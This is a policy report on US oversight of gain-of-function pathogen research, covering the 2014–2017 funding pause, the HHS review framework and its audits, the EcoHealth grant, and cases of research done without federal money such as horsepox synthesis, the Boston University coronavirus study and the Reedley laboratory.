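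The benefits were uneven. Casagrande called some coronavirus work critical because scientists had to adapt the viruses to animals before they could study the human disease or test treatments. That may help explain why MERS studies were among the early exceptions to the pause, although exceptions formally required urgent necessity. For flu, NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) describes the clearest benefit as making seasonal vaccine strains grow better, which already helped manufacturers. The study identified few unique benefits from modifying pandemic flu viruses. Modified bird flu viruses might help with surveillance, but only alongside other advances, and experts disagreed strongly about this.

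### Objections to the numbers

The study's comparisons did not include the actual chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic, which many people wanted to know. Gryphon had no reliable data on how often workers became infected. It knew of no reported infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal flu, but there might have been infections whose reports the team could not access.

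Gryphon did roughly calculate how often such a pandemic would occur. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes Gryphon's assumption that three infections had gone unreported in those laboratories. About 2 percent of infections would lead to a local outbreak, and about 20 percent of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. At three infections in 20 years, that works out to one pandemic in roughly 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years.

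Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that such long intervals make research sound safe even when an accident could kill millions. To show this, he used Gryphon's figures to estimate the danger from bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals:

- Probability of an infection: three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years gives 0.0015 per laboratory per year for seasonal flu. Klotz multiplied this by 0.03, the relative rate for SARS laboratories, because he assumed similar precautions.
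- Probability of a pandemic: he multiplied the result by 0.004, the combined chance that an infection leads to an outbreak and then a pandemic. This gave about 1.8 in 10 million per laboratory per year.
- Expected deaths: he assumed that a pandemic would infect a quarter of the world's population and kill 5 percent of those infected, or about 90 million people. Multiplying by the probability gave 16.4 deaths per laboratory per year.

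He argued that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study with that many expected deaths, and he wanted a ban on making these viruses. He also thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first.

Klotz's figure is an illustration that depends on several guesses. He had no fatality rate for the modified viruses, and he took the chance of spread from seasonal flu, which behaves differently. His adjustment by a factor of 50 also leaves out the monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers. But his main point does not depend on the exact figure. An event expected once in several thousand years can still be an unacceptable risk if it would kill enough people, so officials cannot decide from the interval alone whether to fund the work.

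He also complained that the draft often gave no sources for its data and ignored both CDC's records of accidents with listed pathogens and the recent accidents at CDC itself. If he was right, the chapter on laboratory accidents left out one of the events that prompted the study.

The NSABB's working group admired the study overall but shared some of these concerns. It pointed out that readers could not judge the importance of an increase in risk without a baseline, because even a tenfold increase may not matter if the original risk is tiny, while a small increase in a large risk may. Differences of about twofold were probably within the study's margin of error. No change to a pandemic flu virus appeared to increase the risk greatly, but Gryphon had compared the modified viruses with the 1918 strain, which was already so dangerous that there was little room for an increase.

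The working group also found that Gryphon had not estimated how likely any benefit was or how much it would help, so nobody could directly compare a proposed project's risks with its benefits. Officials could use the study to decide which experiments needed close attention, but not whether a particular experiment was worth doing.

### The board's 2016 recommendations

The board approved its final recommendations unanimously on May 24, 2016. It concluded that most gain-of-function studies did not need more oversight, but it was concerned about a small group of experiments that could reasonably be expected to produce what the 2017 rules called a potential pandemic pathogen. Existing policies did not cover all of these experiments.

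The board recommended that experts from several fields review these proposals before an agency decided on funding, and that oversight continue throughout the research. It wanted an advisory body to evaluate the policy in public and a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, including near misses. It also urged the government to find ways to oversee this work in the United States and by American companies, regardless of who paid for it. One member of the public pointed out that this wording might miss foreign companies working in the country.

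The board said that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, but it did not name any. It wrote eight principles for funding decisions, which left reviewers a great deal of discretion. Among other things, the work had to have scientific merit and be ethically justifiable, the laboratory had to be able to carry it out safely and respond to accidents, and the pathogen it was expected to produce had to be one that could arise in nature.

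The draft principle would have allowed funding only if researchers had no safer method that was feasible and equally effective. It was unclear whether the safer method had to answer the same question or only a similar one, and in a late change members chose the same question. A researcher could then satisfy the principle by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment could answer.

Samuel Stanley, the board's chair, welcomed the move to review projects before funding them and urged the government to end the pause as quickly as possible. He feared the pause had created uncertainty well beyond the affected projects and discouraged young scientists from entering the field.

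### Why the pause ended

The board voted 19 months after the pause began, and the pause lasted almost 19 months more. On January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, OSTP issued guidance recommending that departments review proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding them. A department that set up a suitable review could fund the work again. HHS issued its own procedure eleven months later, on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

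The documents suggest that the pause ended because the government had adopted a review procedure, not because anyone had shown that the risks had fallen. Under the original announcement, the pause would end once the government adopted a new policy, and the research did not have to meet any safety threshold. NIH (2017) explained that it had lifted the pause "in response to" the new HHS framework. Francis Collins, NIH's director, argued that the research helped scientists understand rapidly evolving pathogens and develop countermeasures against them. He expressed confidence that the reviews would help researchers work safely but did not claim that the experiments had become less dangerous.

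The study influenced the policy by helping the board separate a small number of worrying experiments from many routine ones. The pause on routine work ended partly because officials had better grounds for thinking its risk was low. For the disputed experiments, however, the study had identified greater transmissibility in bird flu as a significant source of risk, and the board had found existing oversight insufficient.

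A practical argument for ending the pause this way was that nobody could calculate the absolute risk with any confidence, so requiring proof that it had fallen might have made the pause permanent. Case-by-case review let officials approve safer projects and refuse others. But this argument holds only if reviewers see the proposals that need review and are willing to refuse some of them, and NIH lifted the pause before anyone could observe whether either condition was met.

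### Supporters and critics of the decision

Scientists who welcomed the end of the pause described stalled work and years of uncertainty. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that colleagues had been in limbo and had spent a great deal of time justifying their research. Kawaoka's team had used a system without live virus to find changes that helped bird flu proteins work in mammalian cells. It now planned to propose testing how those changes affected the virus's ability to copy itself, a question the pause had blocked. The evidence of wider damage was weaker, since Stanley and others offered impressions instead of counts of canceled projects or departing scientists. Some of the harm they described came from confusion about what the pause covered, which clearer instructions could have reduced.

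Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had called the pause "really excellent news" in 2014, considered the new system a small step forward. He approved of department-level review and thought the framework defined the most worrying research appropriately, but he objected to the rule on safer alternatives. He argued that if a researcher asked whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment could answer with certainty, so the project would always satisfy the rule. He also thought the answer would be of little use, because every natural strain is different. The board's wording change in 2016 had made this objection harder to address.

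Thomas Inglesby, by then at Johns Hopkins, called the requirement for review before funding excellent but wanted to see it work before the pause ended. He said the framework did not explain how reviewers should weigh risks against benefits or decide whether a laboratory could do the work safely. He suggested that agencies publish their experience with the reviews. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012, believed scientists could do the work safely but was still concerned about publication. The framework called for responsible communication of results but did not specify which details should be public and which should go only to people who needed them.

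The critics were right that the government had left the central question open. It had decided who would weigh an experiment's risks and benefits and which principles they would use, but it still had no common measure for comparing the two. The benefits are still disputed. In January 2026, GAO found that this research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease, but that experts did not broadly agree on what it had directly led to.

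### The two H5N1 projects

In 2018, HHS applied the new procedure to the work that had started the controversy. It reviewed two H5N1 projects that the pause had stopped, one from Kawaoka's laboratory and one from Fouchier's, and allowed both to resume. HHS did not announce the decisions, and the public learned of them in February 2019, when *Science* reported them.

When GAO later examined HHS oversight, it obtained the files on the two awards and confirmed that both involved enhancing potential pandemic pathogens to make them more transmissible. Outside scientists could not see those files when HHS made its decisions, so they could not tell how reviewers had weighed the benefits against the danger of an accident, or whether the reviewers had accepted a narrow research question as proof that no safer method would work. The approvals might have been sound, but the secrecy prevented the public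 test of the framework that Inglesby had wanted before the pause ended.

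## How the 2017 review system missed research

The department-level reviews that allowed NIH to lift the funding pause in December 2017 brought together experts from across HHS. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), another HHS agency, coordinated the reviews. According to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, the 2017 framework replaced HHS's earlier special reviews of H5N1 proposals. It covered any pathogen that met its definition, so it should have reached much more research than those reviews had. But the experts could review only the projects that a funding agency sent them, and they received four in more than six years.

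### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a virologist at an American university asks NIH to pay for a five-year study of a flu virus that circulates in animals. Most of the work is routine, but one experiment might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. The university's reviewers have approved the plan, as they must before NIH considers it.

At NIH, peer reviewers, most of them scientists from outside the government, first score a proposal for scientific merit. An advisory council then considers whether it fits the funding institute's priorities. GAO reported in 2026 that NIH also asks peer reviewers to point out biological hazards and judge whether the planned precautions are adequate. The peer reviewers can recommend against funding work that could endanger the public, but they do not decide whether the department should see a proposal. A proposal that scores badly goes no further,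 so the department's reviewers never learn of it.

A proposal that scores well goes to program staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the institute behind all four referrals, who check whether it involves a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Their instructions were to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to pass a proposal to an internal committee, according to an audit by the HHS inspector general, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). But staff could still end the process here, for example by concluding that the animal virus was not a potential pandemic pathogen because nobody had shown that it could infect people.

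Whether an experiment needed review also depended on its purpose. The framework excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing wild viruses, and vaccine development and production, such as making strains that grow quickly. The same change to a virus could therefore require review in basic research but not in vaccine development.

If staff pass the proposal on, a committee of NIAID program staff and leaders decides whether it needs department-level review. If the committee decides it doesn't, the department never sees the proposal. Otherwise, the researcher can go ahead with the review, change or remove the experiment, or submit a new proposal. Removing the experiment may be the safest outcome, but NIAID alone then judges whether the revised plan still needs review.

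Suppose the researcher keeps the experiment and NIAID refers it. The department's review group then considers eight criteria:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No safer method that is feasible and equally effective could answer the same question.
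- The researcher and institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
- The researchers expect to communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows the government to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The group then advises NIAID on whether the work is acceptable and what extra safeguards it needs. NIAID makes the final decision and reports it to the group and to OSTP. If NIAID funds the project, it writes any safeguards into the award and checks that the researcher follows them.

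There is no public sign that NIAID ignored the department's advice, though it could have. GAO found that NIAID had added the recommended conditions to the two awards GAO examined, and NIAID did not fund the experiments that, according to ASPR, the department found unacceptable. The framework was weaker at the earlier stages, when NIAID decided which research the department would review.

A project can also become more dangerous after it receives funding. ASPR officials told GAO that they could require a funding agency to report unexpected results from an approved project. But if the department had never reviewed a project, it would depend on the researcher to tell NIAID and on NIAID to pass the information on.

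### The meaning of "reasonably anticipated"

GAO audited the framework between September 2021 and January 2023. It compared HHS's policies with its five elements of effective oversight, read the files on the two bird flu awards, and interviewed officials, nine experts and an organization that represents biosafety officers. GAO did not rescreen the proposals that NIH had decided not to refer, so it could identify ways for research to go unreviewed but not how much had.

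GAO's main concern was the test for referral. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but the framework did not explain how likely that result had to be. It referred to the NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that those examples only repeated the definition. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others could take it to mean certain.

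These readings matter most when a result is unlikely but would be very harmful. Suppose scientists think an experiment has a one-in-five chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic. Under either reading, they would not have to refer the experiment, although few people would accept that risk without further review.

Officials disagreed about whether the framework's criteria were clear enough. HHS and CDC officials acknowledged that the wording left room for subjective judgment and said more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined and adequate. GAO noted that NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, which suggested that its staff needed more guidance than the framework gave them.

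The rule could reasonably leave some room for judgment, because scientists often cannot put a number on the chance that an experiment will make a virus more dangerous, and an exact threshold could suggest false precision. NIAID's instruction to include doubtful cases was also a sensible response to a vague rule. But the instruction came from the institute that wanted to fund the research, and the department had no routine way to check whether staff followed it. HHS OIG later recommended that NIH find out whether they did.

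### Why HHS kept its reviewers secret

GAO also tried to assess whether the review group had the right expertise, but HHS did not disclose enough about its members. The framework listed the fields the group should cover, including biosafety, law, ethics and public health preparedness, but not the members' qualifications or the HHS agencies they should come from. The group's chair chose the members and a senior HHS official confirmed them, but the department's procedures did not clearly explain how the chair made those choices.

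HHS had several reasons for this secrecy. The chair said it protected members' privacy and the integrity of the reviews. Officials told GAO that agency staff had faced threats to their safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. HHS also wanted to protect researchers' intellectual property, and NIH said confidentiality let reviewers criticize proposals candidly.

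These are good reasons to withhold names and unpublished research plans, but HHS could have protected both and still described the group's expertise and methods. NIH already publishes how it selects its peer reviewers and what qualifications they need. HHS itself told GAO that the group consisted of department officials, including staff from the Select Agent Program, and that it examined a laboratory's safety record. A biosafety specialist said at a public meeting in 2022 that safety practices vary so much between institutions that outsiders could not tell how the group decided whether a laboratory was safe enough.

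GAO had recommended a clearer referral test and public information about reviews. In March 2025, HHS told GAO that it was still working on both.

### What the four referrals can show

ASPR's *Research Reviews* describes what happened to each project. An earlier version of the page, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, adds that the last project consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens.

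| Year referred | Project | Department's conclusion, according to ASPR | NIAID's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of bird flu, under an award whose title names the H7N9 strain | Acceptable with changes | Funded it with conditions |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded it with conditions |
| 2019 | Influenza research center | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
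| 2024 | Details not public | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The department rejected the disputed work as proposed in two of the four reviews. For the two projects it approved, the group concluded that no safer method could answer the same question. ASPR does not explain how the group defined those questions, although critics had warned in 2017 that any project would meet this criterion if its question were defined narrowly enough.

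GAO and ASPR give conflicting accounts of the group's advice on the 2019 project. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found the project acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. ASPR reports that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. In both accounts, NIAID did not pay for that work. HHS has not published the group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

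NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins listed in the DURC policies. Comparing this figure with the four referrals to the department does not give a miss rate, meaning the share of proposals that NIH should have referred but did not.

The larger figure counts any project that uses a listed agent, including studies that do nothing to make it more dangerous. Fauci's institute had found only 10 DURC projects in its first search in 2012, and the 2017 framework covered a different and in some ways narrower category. The figure also leaves out some work the framework could cover, because the DURC list contained no coronaviruses. Projects lasting several years are counted again each year, and NIH officials warned that the yearly figures could not be added up. Multiplying them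 by six and a half years would give 1,300 to 1,950 projects, but would count many more than once.

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many proposals met the framework's definition and how many of those NIAID failed to refer. Nobody has published either number. HHS could have estimated both by asking independent reviewers to apply the definition to a random sample of the proposals NIAID did not refer. Without that check, the small number of referrals might mean that few researchers proposed this kind of work, that researchers removed it when NIAID raised concerns, or that NIAID overlooked it.

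### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented case of NIAID not referring a project involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases pass from animals to people. In May 2014, NIH gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect humans. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The research included making chimeras, which are viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses.

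The problems with NIH's oversight of the grant do not depend on the origin of COVID-19, which remains in dispute. GAO has noted that investigators may be unable to tell some laboratory changes to a virus from natural variation. NIH told the inspector general that it did not believe the experiments at issue were connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

In May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's second annual report, NIAID warned that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the planned viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It offered to stop work and inform NIAID if any of them grew much better than expected. In July, NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made these steps a condition of the grant.

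NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018 under the new framework and decided not to refer it to the department. But the terms for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times (one log) better than the natural strain. Further research might then need department-level review. NIH officials told GAO that they used growth as a warning sign because there was little data on how harmful or transmissible these new viruses were.

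The fifth year ended in May 2019, and EcoHealth's progress report was due by the end of September. EcoHealth began the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 3, 2021, after NIH had asked for it. Under NIH's rules, staff had to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but they waited nearly two years. After reading the report, NIH concluded that a virus had crossed the growth threshold and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

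EcoHealth disputed both findings. It said that NIH's system had locked it out in July 2019 because the grant had been renewed, and that NIH had not answered its questions or phone calls. HHS OIG found no correspondence about technical problems. Lauer (2021), writing for NIH to ask for the missing report, cited a rule that grantees must submit an interim report while NIH considers a renewal.

EcoHealth also said that NIH had misinterpreted the experiment and that it had already reported it in its fourth annual report. NIH could not determine whether the two reports covered the same experiment. The inspector general did not assess the scientific results or whether NIAID should have referred the grant, which would have required scientific expertise that the auditors did not have.

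In its audit, HHS OIG agreed with NIH that describing a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should report. HHS OIG lists one of the audit's 15 recommendations, that NIH define "immediate notification", as still open. The lack of clear instructions mattered more than the lateness of the annual report. Even an on-time report could have arrived four months after the year's work ended, so only a prompt warning could have stopped the experiments while they were under way.

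NIH also depended on EcoHealth to monitor the Wuhan laboratory, because the laboratory received NIH money through EcoHealth and had no direct relationship with the agency. In April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the laboratory and then terminated the grant, without giving a valid reason or explaining how to appeal. It reversed the termination in July but immediately suspended the grant. When NIH later asked for the laboratory's scientific records, EcoHealth could not get them. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had cut off the laboratory's funding 18 months before the request. The inspector general replied that federal rules still required EcoHealth to have access to the records. Both points are fair, and they show that funding conditions give a funder much less influence over a foreign laboratory once the funding stops.

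### NIH's defense of its decision

NIH argued that the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the bat coronaviruses could infect humans, which meant they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in people.

This is a plausible reading of the framework. The growth threshold does not prove that NIAID expected a dangerous result, because a funder can sensibly take precautions against something it considers unlikely. Sending every study of an unfamiliar animal virus to the department could also have overwhelmed reviewers with low-risk work.

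But NIH's first argument exposes a weakness in the definition. The less scientists knew about a virus, the harder it was to show that it could cause a pandemic, and the easier it was for research on it to avoid review. The growth condition was a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but it worked only if EcoHealth reported promptly and NIH noticed when EcoHealth did not.

NIAID also decided without the department, perhaps correctly, that the framework did not apply to two later EcoHealth grants. In April 2020, staff reviewing a proposal to study emerging viruses in Southeast Asia noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens. They asked EcoHealth for more information and decided within about a week that the framework did not apply. They added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop and notify NIAID if certain results occurred, but did not send the proposal to NIAID's own review committee.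 For a grant to study Nipah virus in Bangladesh, NIAID said that it had checked the application and found it outside the framework, but gave the inspector general no further record of whether it had considered a referral.

NIH agreed or generally agreed with the inspector general's recommendations. It had already imposed stricter conditions on EcoHealth in August 2022, including progress reports and inspections of its partners' facilities every six months.

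### Coronavirus research outside the select agent list

The Select Agent Program could in principle catch dangerous work that the framework missed, but the COVID-19 pandemic made that difficult. CDC did not add SARS-CoV-2 to the program's list because the reporting, registration and background-check rules would have slowed testing and the development of treatments. HHS could exempt people and institutions from these rules during an emergency, but by law for no more than 60 days.

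CDC instead listed a narrow group of laboratory-made viruses. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the program about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. That November, CDC began regulating viruses made by adding genetic material from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2. The rule did not cover research that Boston University scientists posted in October 2022, because they had combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2.

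CDC could regulate the first type of experiment without slowing the pandemic response, but it learned of the planned work only because someone chose to report it. In June 2023, CDC sought legal authority to exempt a listed agent from some or all of the rules during an outbreak. That authority would let it list a new virus and oversee risky research on it without placing the same burdens on clinics.

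### The 2023 and 2026 recommendations

The NSABB examined the same system during GAO's audit. In February 2022 the government asked the board to evaluate the 2017 framework and the DURC policies (NSABB, 2023). In its final report in March 2023, the board recommended that reviewers consider the pathogen an experiment might produce, even if the starting organism was not a potential pandemic pathogen. It also recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

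Under the first change, NIAID could no longer have excluded a bat virus just because nobody had shown that it infected people. But NIAID would still have had to decide what result was reasonable to expect, so it would still have needed the clearer standard that GAO wanted.

In January 2026, GAO gave a more favorable account of how HHS agencies assess risk. It found their procedures for all pathogen research generally consistent with the federal laboratory safety manual. Reviewers had to identify hazards, assess the planned precautions and deal with any concerns before approving the work. But GAO did not assess whether reviewers had reached the right decision on each project.

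GAO again found that HHS published too little. HHS agencies already reported to the White House on the DURC projects they supported and the measures they took to reduce the risks, but did not give the public this information. FDA officials said they did not publish it because no rule required them to. ASPR and CDC officials supported releasing more general information, such as how many pathogen projects agencies reviewed and how many they rejected because of the risks.

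GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks, and the total number of higher-risk projects it supported. This information would show how often agencies changed or refused risky work, but not how many proposals NIAID had wrongly kept from HHS. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. It replied that it had suspended all dangerous gain-of-function research and would ensure transparency once the government had a new policy.

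## Research done without federal money

NIH could question EcoHealth's experiments because EcoHealth sought NIH funding. Most federal rules on pathogen research don't apply to a company or foundation that pays for its own. The 2017 framework covered only grant applications to HHS's funding agencies. The DURC policies went further, because a university that took federal life-science money had to apply them to all its work with the 15 listed agents, whoever paid for it. But an institution without federal life-science money had no duties under the framework or the DURC policies.

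### What officials knew about private research

The government wrote the 2017 rules on the assumption that federal money supported most research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. OSTP officials told GAO that this was their understanding when they wrote the guidance, but neither they nor National Security Council staff could tell GAO how much of the research was privately funded.

The nearest figure is a 2023 estimate, reported by the Congressional Research Service, that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. The estimate comes from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that conducted the government's risk-benefit study. It is a poor measure of how much risky research is done without federal money, because it counts all research on human pathogens, including work that doesn't make a pathogen more dangerous, and because some companies do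 their research with federal grants and contracts. Still, a quarter is too large a share for officials to assume that the risky part is negligible.

GAO also worried that officials might not know where private research was happening. HHS has no power to license or regulate a new laboratory unless the laboratory plans to use or store a listed agent, so HHS may never learn that a private laboratory exists. GAO warned that harm could come from "unknown actors in unknown locations conducting high-risk research".

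Funding rules may even move research to places where it is harder to monitor. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the government stops paying for gain-of-function research, scientists might take it to private companies or to countries with fewer restrictions. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the possibility matters more since the July 2026 ban, under which the government only asks institutions without federal money to adopt similar rules voluntarily.

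### Horsepox: an American company and a Canadian laboratory

In March 2017 an American biotechnology company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from horsepox, a virus that scientists considered extinct. Tonix had given modest funding to David Evans's team at the University of Alberta in Canada, which rebuilt the virus from the genetic sequence of a sample taken from a horse in Mongolia in 1976. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz 2018) describes this as the first time anyone had built a virus from the group that includes horsepox and smallpox from scratch.

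Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the smallpox virus, and scientists need a WHO committee's permission to work with it. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that Evans's paper made it easier to get around these controls by building smallpox instead of obtaining a sample. Some virologists replied that the paper was not a major technical advance. Inglesby answered that publishing the full details in one place was still unwise.

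The university's biosafety officers reviewed and approved the project, and the team reported following Canada's national biosafety standard. But biosafety review mainly addresses accidents, such as infections among laboratory staff or nearby animals. The main danger here came from the published information, which even a perfectly run laboratory could not contain. Evans thought the authorities "may not have fully appreciated" the significance of using commercial DNA suppliers and the mail to build a virus.

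Evans sat on the WHO committee that controls smallpox research, but nobody asked the committee to approve the project, and it learned of the work only after the team had finished. Scientists and health experts then wrote to the publisher to oppose publication. The publisher replied that its own advisory committee had reviewed the paper, and published it in January 2018. The deliberations of the publisher's committee have not been published.

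No reviewer had to ask whether a new vaccine was worth the risk. Koblentz broke the company's argument into four claims, all of which had to be true for the project to deliver its full benefit:

- The modern smallpox vaccine descends directly from horsepox.
- The older virus would make a safer vaccine.
- Existing vaccines are not safe enough.
- There is significant demand for a new one.

Koblentz found serious weaknesses in all four claims. Newer vaccines did not cause the heart problems associated with older ones, and the US government had said it did not want to pay for a new type. No other buyer was large enough to justify the cost. An independent group could have examined these claims before the work began. Instead, Koblentz published his analysis about two months after the paper appeared.

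No one had to ask whether the team could get the virus some other way, either. Evans said his team had to synthesize horsepox to study it, according to KPBS's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). But Inglesby reports that CDC had a strain and later said it would have shared it. The 2017 framework's criteria included both benefits and safer methods, but they applied only to proposals seeking HHS money.

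It is uncertain whether oversight would have been better if the laboratory had been in the United States. In Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, Fauci said the proposal would certainly have needed more approvals, though he did not know whether it would have received them. A case study from the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2024) concluded that US biosecurity policies, as written, would not have applied to horsepox. A local biosafety committee would probably have reviewed the risk of accidents, but it would have considered misuse only if its own practice went beyond federal policy. The local review also depends on NIH's guidelines, so a company working in its own laboratory without NIH support could have skipped it.

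### Boston University: whose experiment was it?

Boston University received NIH money but said that none of it had paid for the coronavirus experiments its scientists described in October 2022. The scientists had combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2 to learn what makes some versions of the virus more harmful than others. In mice that are very sensitive to COVID-19, the new virus killed 80 percent, while the original strain killed all of them, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. A British tabloid wrote that scientists had created a deadly new strain. The mouse results suggest that the new virus was less dangerous than the original strain, but whether the scientists had enhanced a virus also depends on how the new virus compared with the other strain they used.

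The dispute with NIH was about disclosure. Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, said the university had not cleared the work with NIH because it had funded the work itself. *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* (Branswell, 2022) reports that the laboratory's biosafety committee and the city's Public Health Commission had approved the research. Emily Erbelding, an official at NIAID, said her institute should have heard about it beforehand. NIH said it was examining whether its grants policy or the 2017 framework applied (The Hill, *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*).

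The scientists had weakened the university's position by crediting five NIH grants in their paper. On October 20, Lauer (2022) asked the university to explain by October 25 how each grant related to the experiments. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the scientists should not have cited three of the grants, because the work did not arise directly from them or fall within their scope. Waters thought it was right to cite the other two, which had paid for instruments. The university told CBS News that it had no obligation to disclose the research and that NIAID's money had only helped develop "tools and platforms."

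Both sides had a reasonable argument. If buying a shared instrument gave NIH authority over every experiment that used it, the agency would have to monitor a lot of research it had not chosen to support. But if NIH's authority depends only on who pays an experiment's direct costs, a laboratory can build its capacity with federal money and then pay for its riskiest experiment with other money.

Direct NIH funding might not have settled the question either. Zimmer and Mueller reported that the federal guidance was vague about what scientists had to disclose after NIH approved a proposal, and that officials did not generally apply it to experiments scientists thought of later. The DURC policies also did not cover coronaviruses, so the only approvals the university could point to were local.

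### Reedley: a laboratory nobody was watching

The universities in Alberta and Boston had biosafety staff, and their scientists published their work. In Reedley, a California farming town of about 26,000 people, the authorities discovered a laboratory by accident. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found workers in lab coats, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, used a false name and sold fraudulent medical test kits. The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

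Harper reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed the site contained no weapons of mass destruction. The city obtained a warrant, inspected the building in March 2023 and asked CDC for help. Local officials told the committee that CDC refused to speak with them and that its staff sometimes hung up on them. CDC inspectors arrived in May, after Jim Costa, the local member of Congress, intervened.

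The inspectors listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, by reading labels. They did not test any samples, although thousands of vials had coded, unclear or missing labels and local officials offered to pay for the tests. CDC then reported that it had found no evidence of select agents. In July, people clearing the building emailed CDC to report a freezer labeled "Ebola", which is a select agent, but by the time CDC answered the next morning, they had destroyed the contents under a court order. No photograph of the label was available, and a CDC official did not recall seeing it, so nobody can establish what the freezer held.

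CDC strongly disputed the committee's report. It told Newsweek that it had responded to local requests and had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. The committee relied heavily on interviews with local officials, so its account of the phone calls mainly gives their side. But the committee also obtained an email in which CDC staff said they saw no urgent need to test the samples.

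CDC's point about its authority explains why it did not take over the site, but not why it declined to test samples that local officials wanted to give it. According to those officials, a CDC employee later said that the agency could not legally test a vial unless its label named a select agent. Such a rule would have let someone avoid federal testing by removing a label. The committee found no such law and pointed out that CDC had tested unlabeled material suspected of containing anthrax.

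The city and county had to dispose of everything themselves. "We were told to figure it out," one local official said in an article posted by the Office of Congressman Jim Costa. The city covered the $350,000 cleanup through a claim against the property under an old ordinance, not with federal grants. The city and county also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed material, which was dismissed.

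The FDA, which regulates medical tests, eventually arrested Zhu. Its 2023 complaint charged him with selling misbranded test kits and making false statements, but not with any offense involving the pathogens. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that he was later convicted on 12 counts, including conspiracy, fraud and lying to the FDA. The court scheduled a November 16, 2026, hearing on his request for a new trial and set sentencing for December 14.

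In February 2026, investigators searched another suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023. This time they sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal forensic laboratory, but the FBI said poor storage had degraded many of them, making them hard to identify with certainty (Howell, 2026, *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*).

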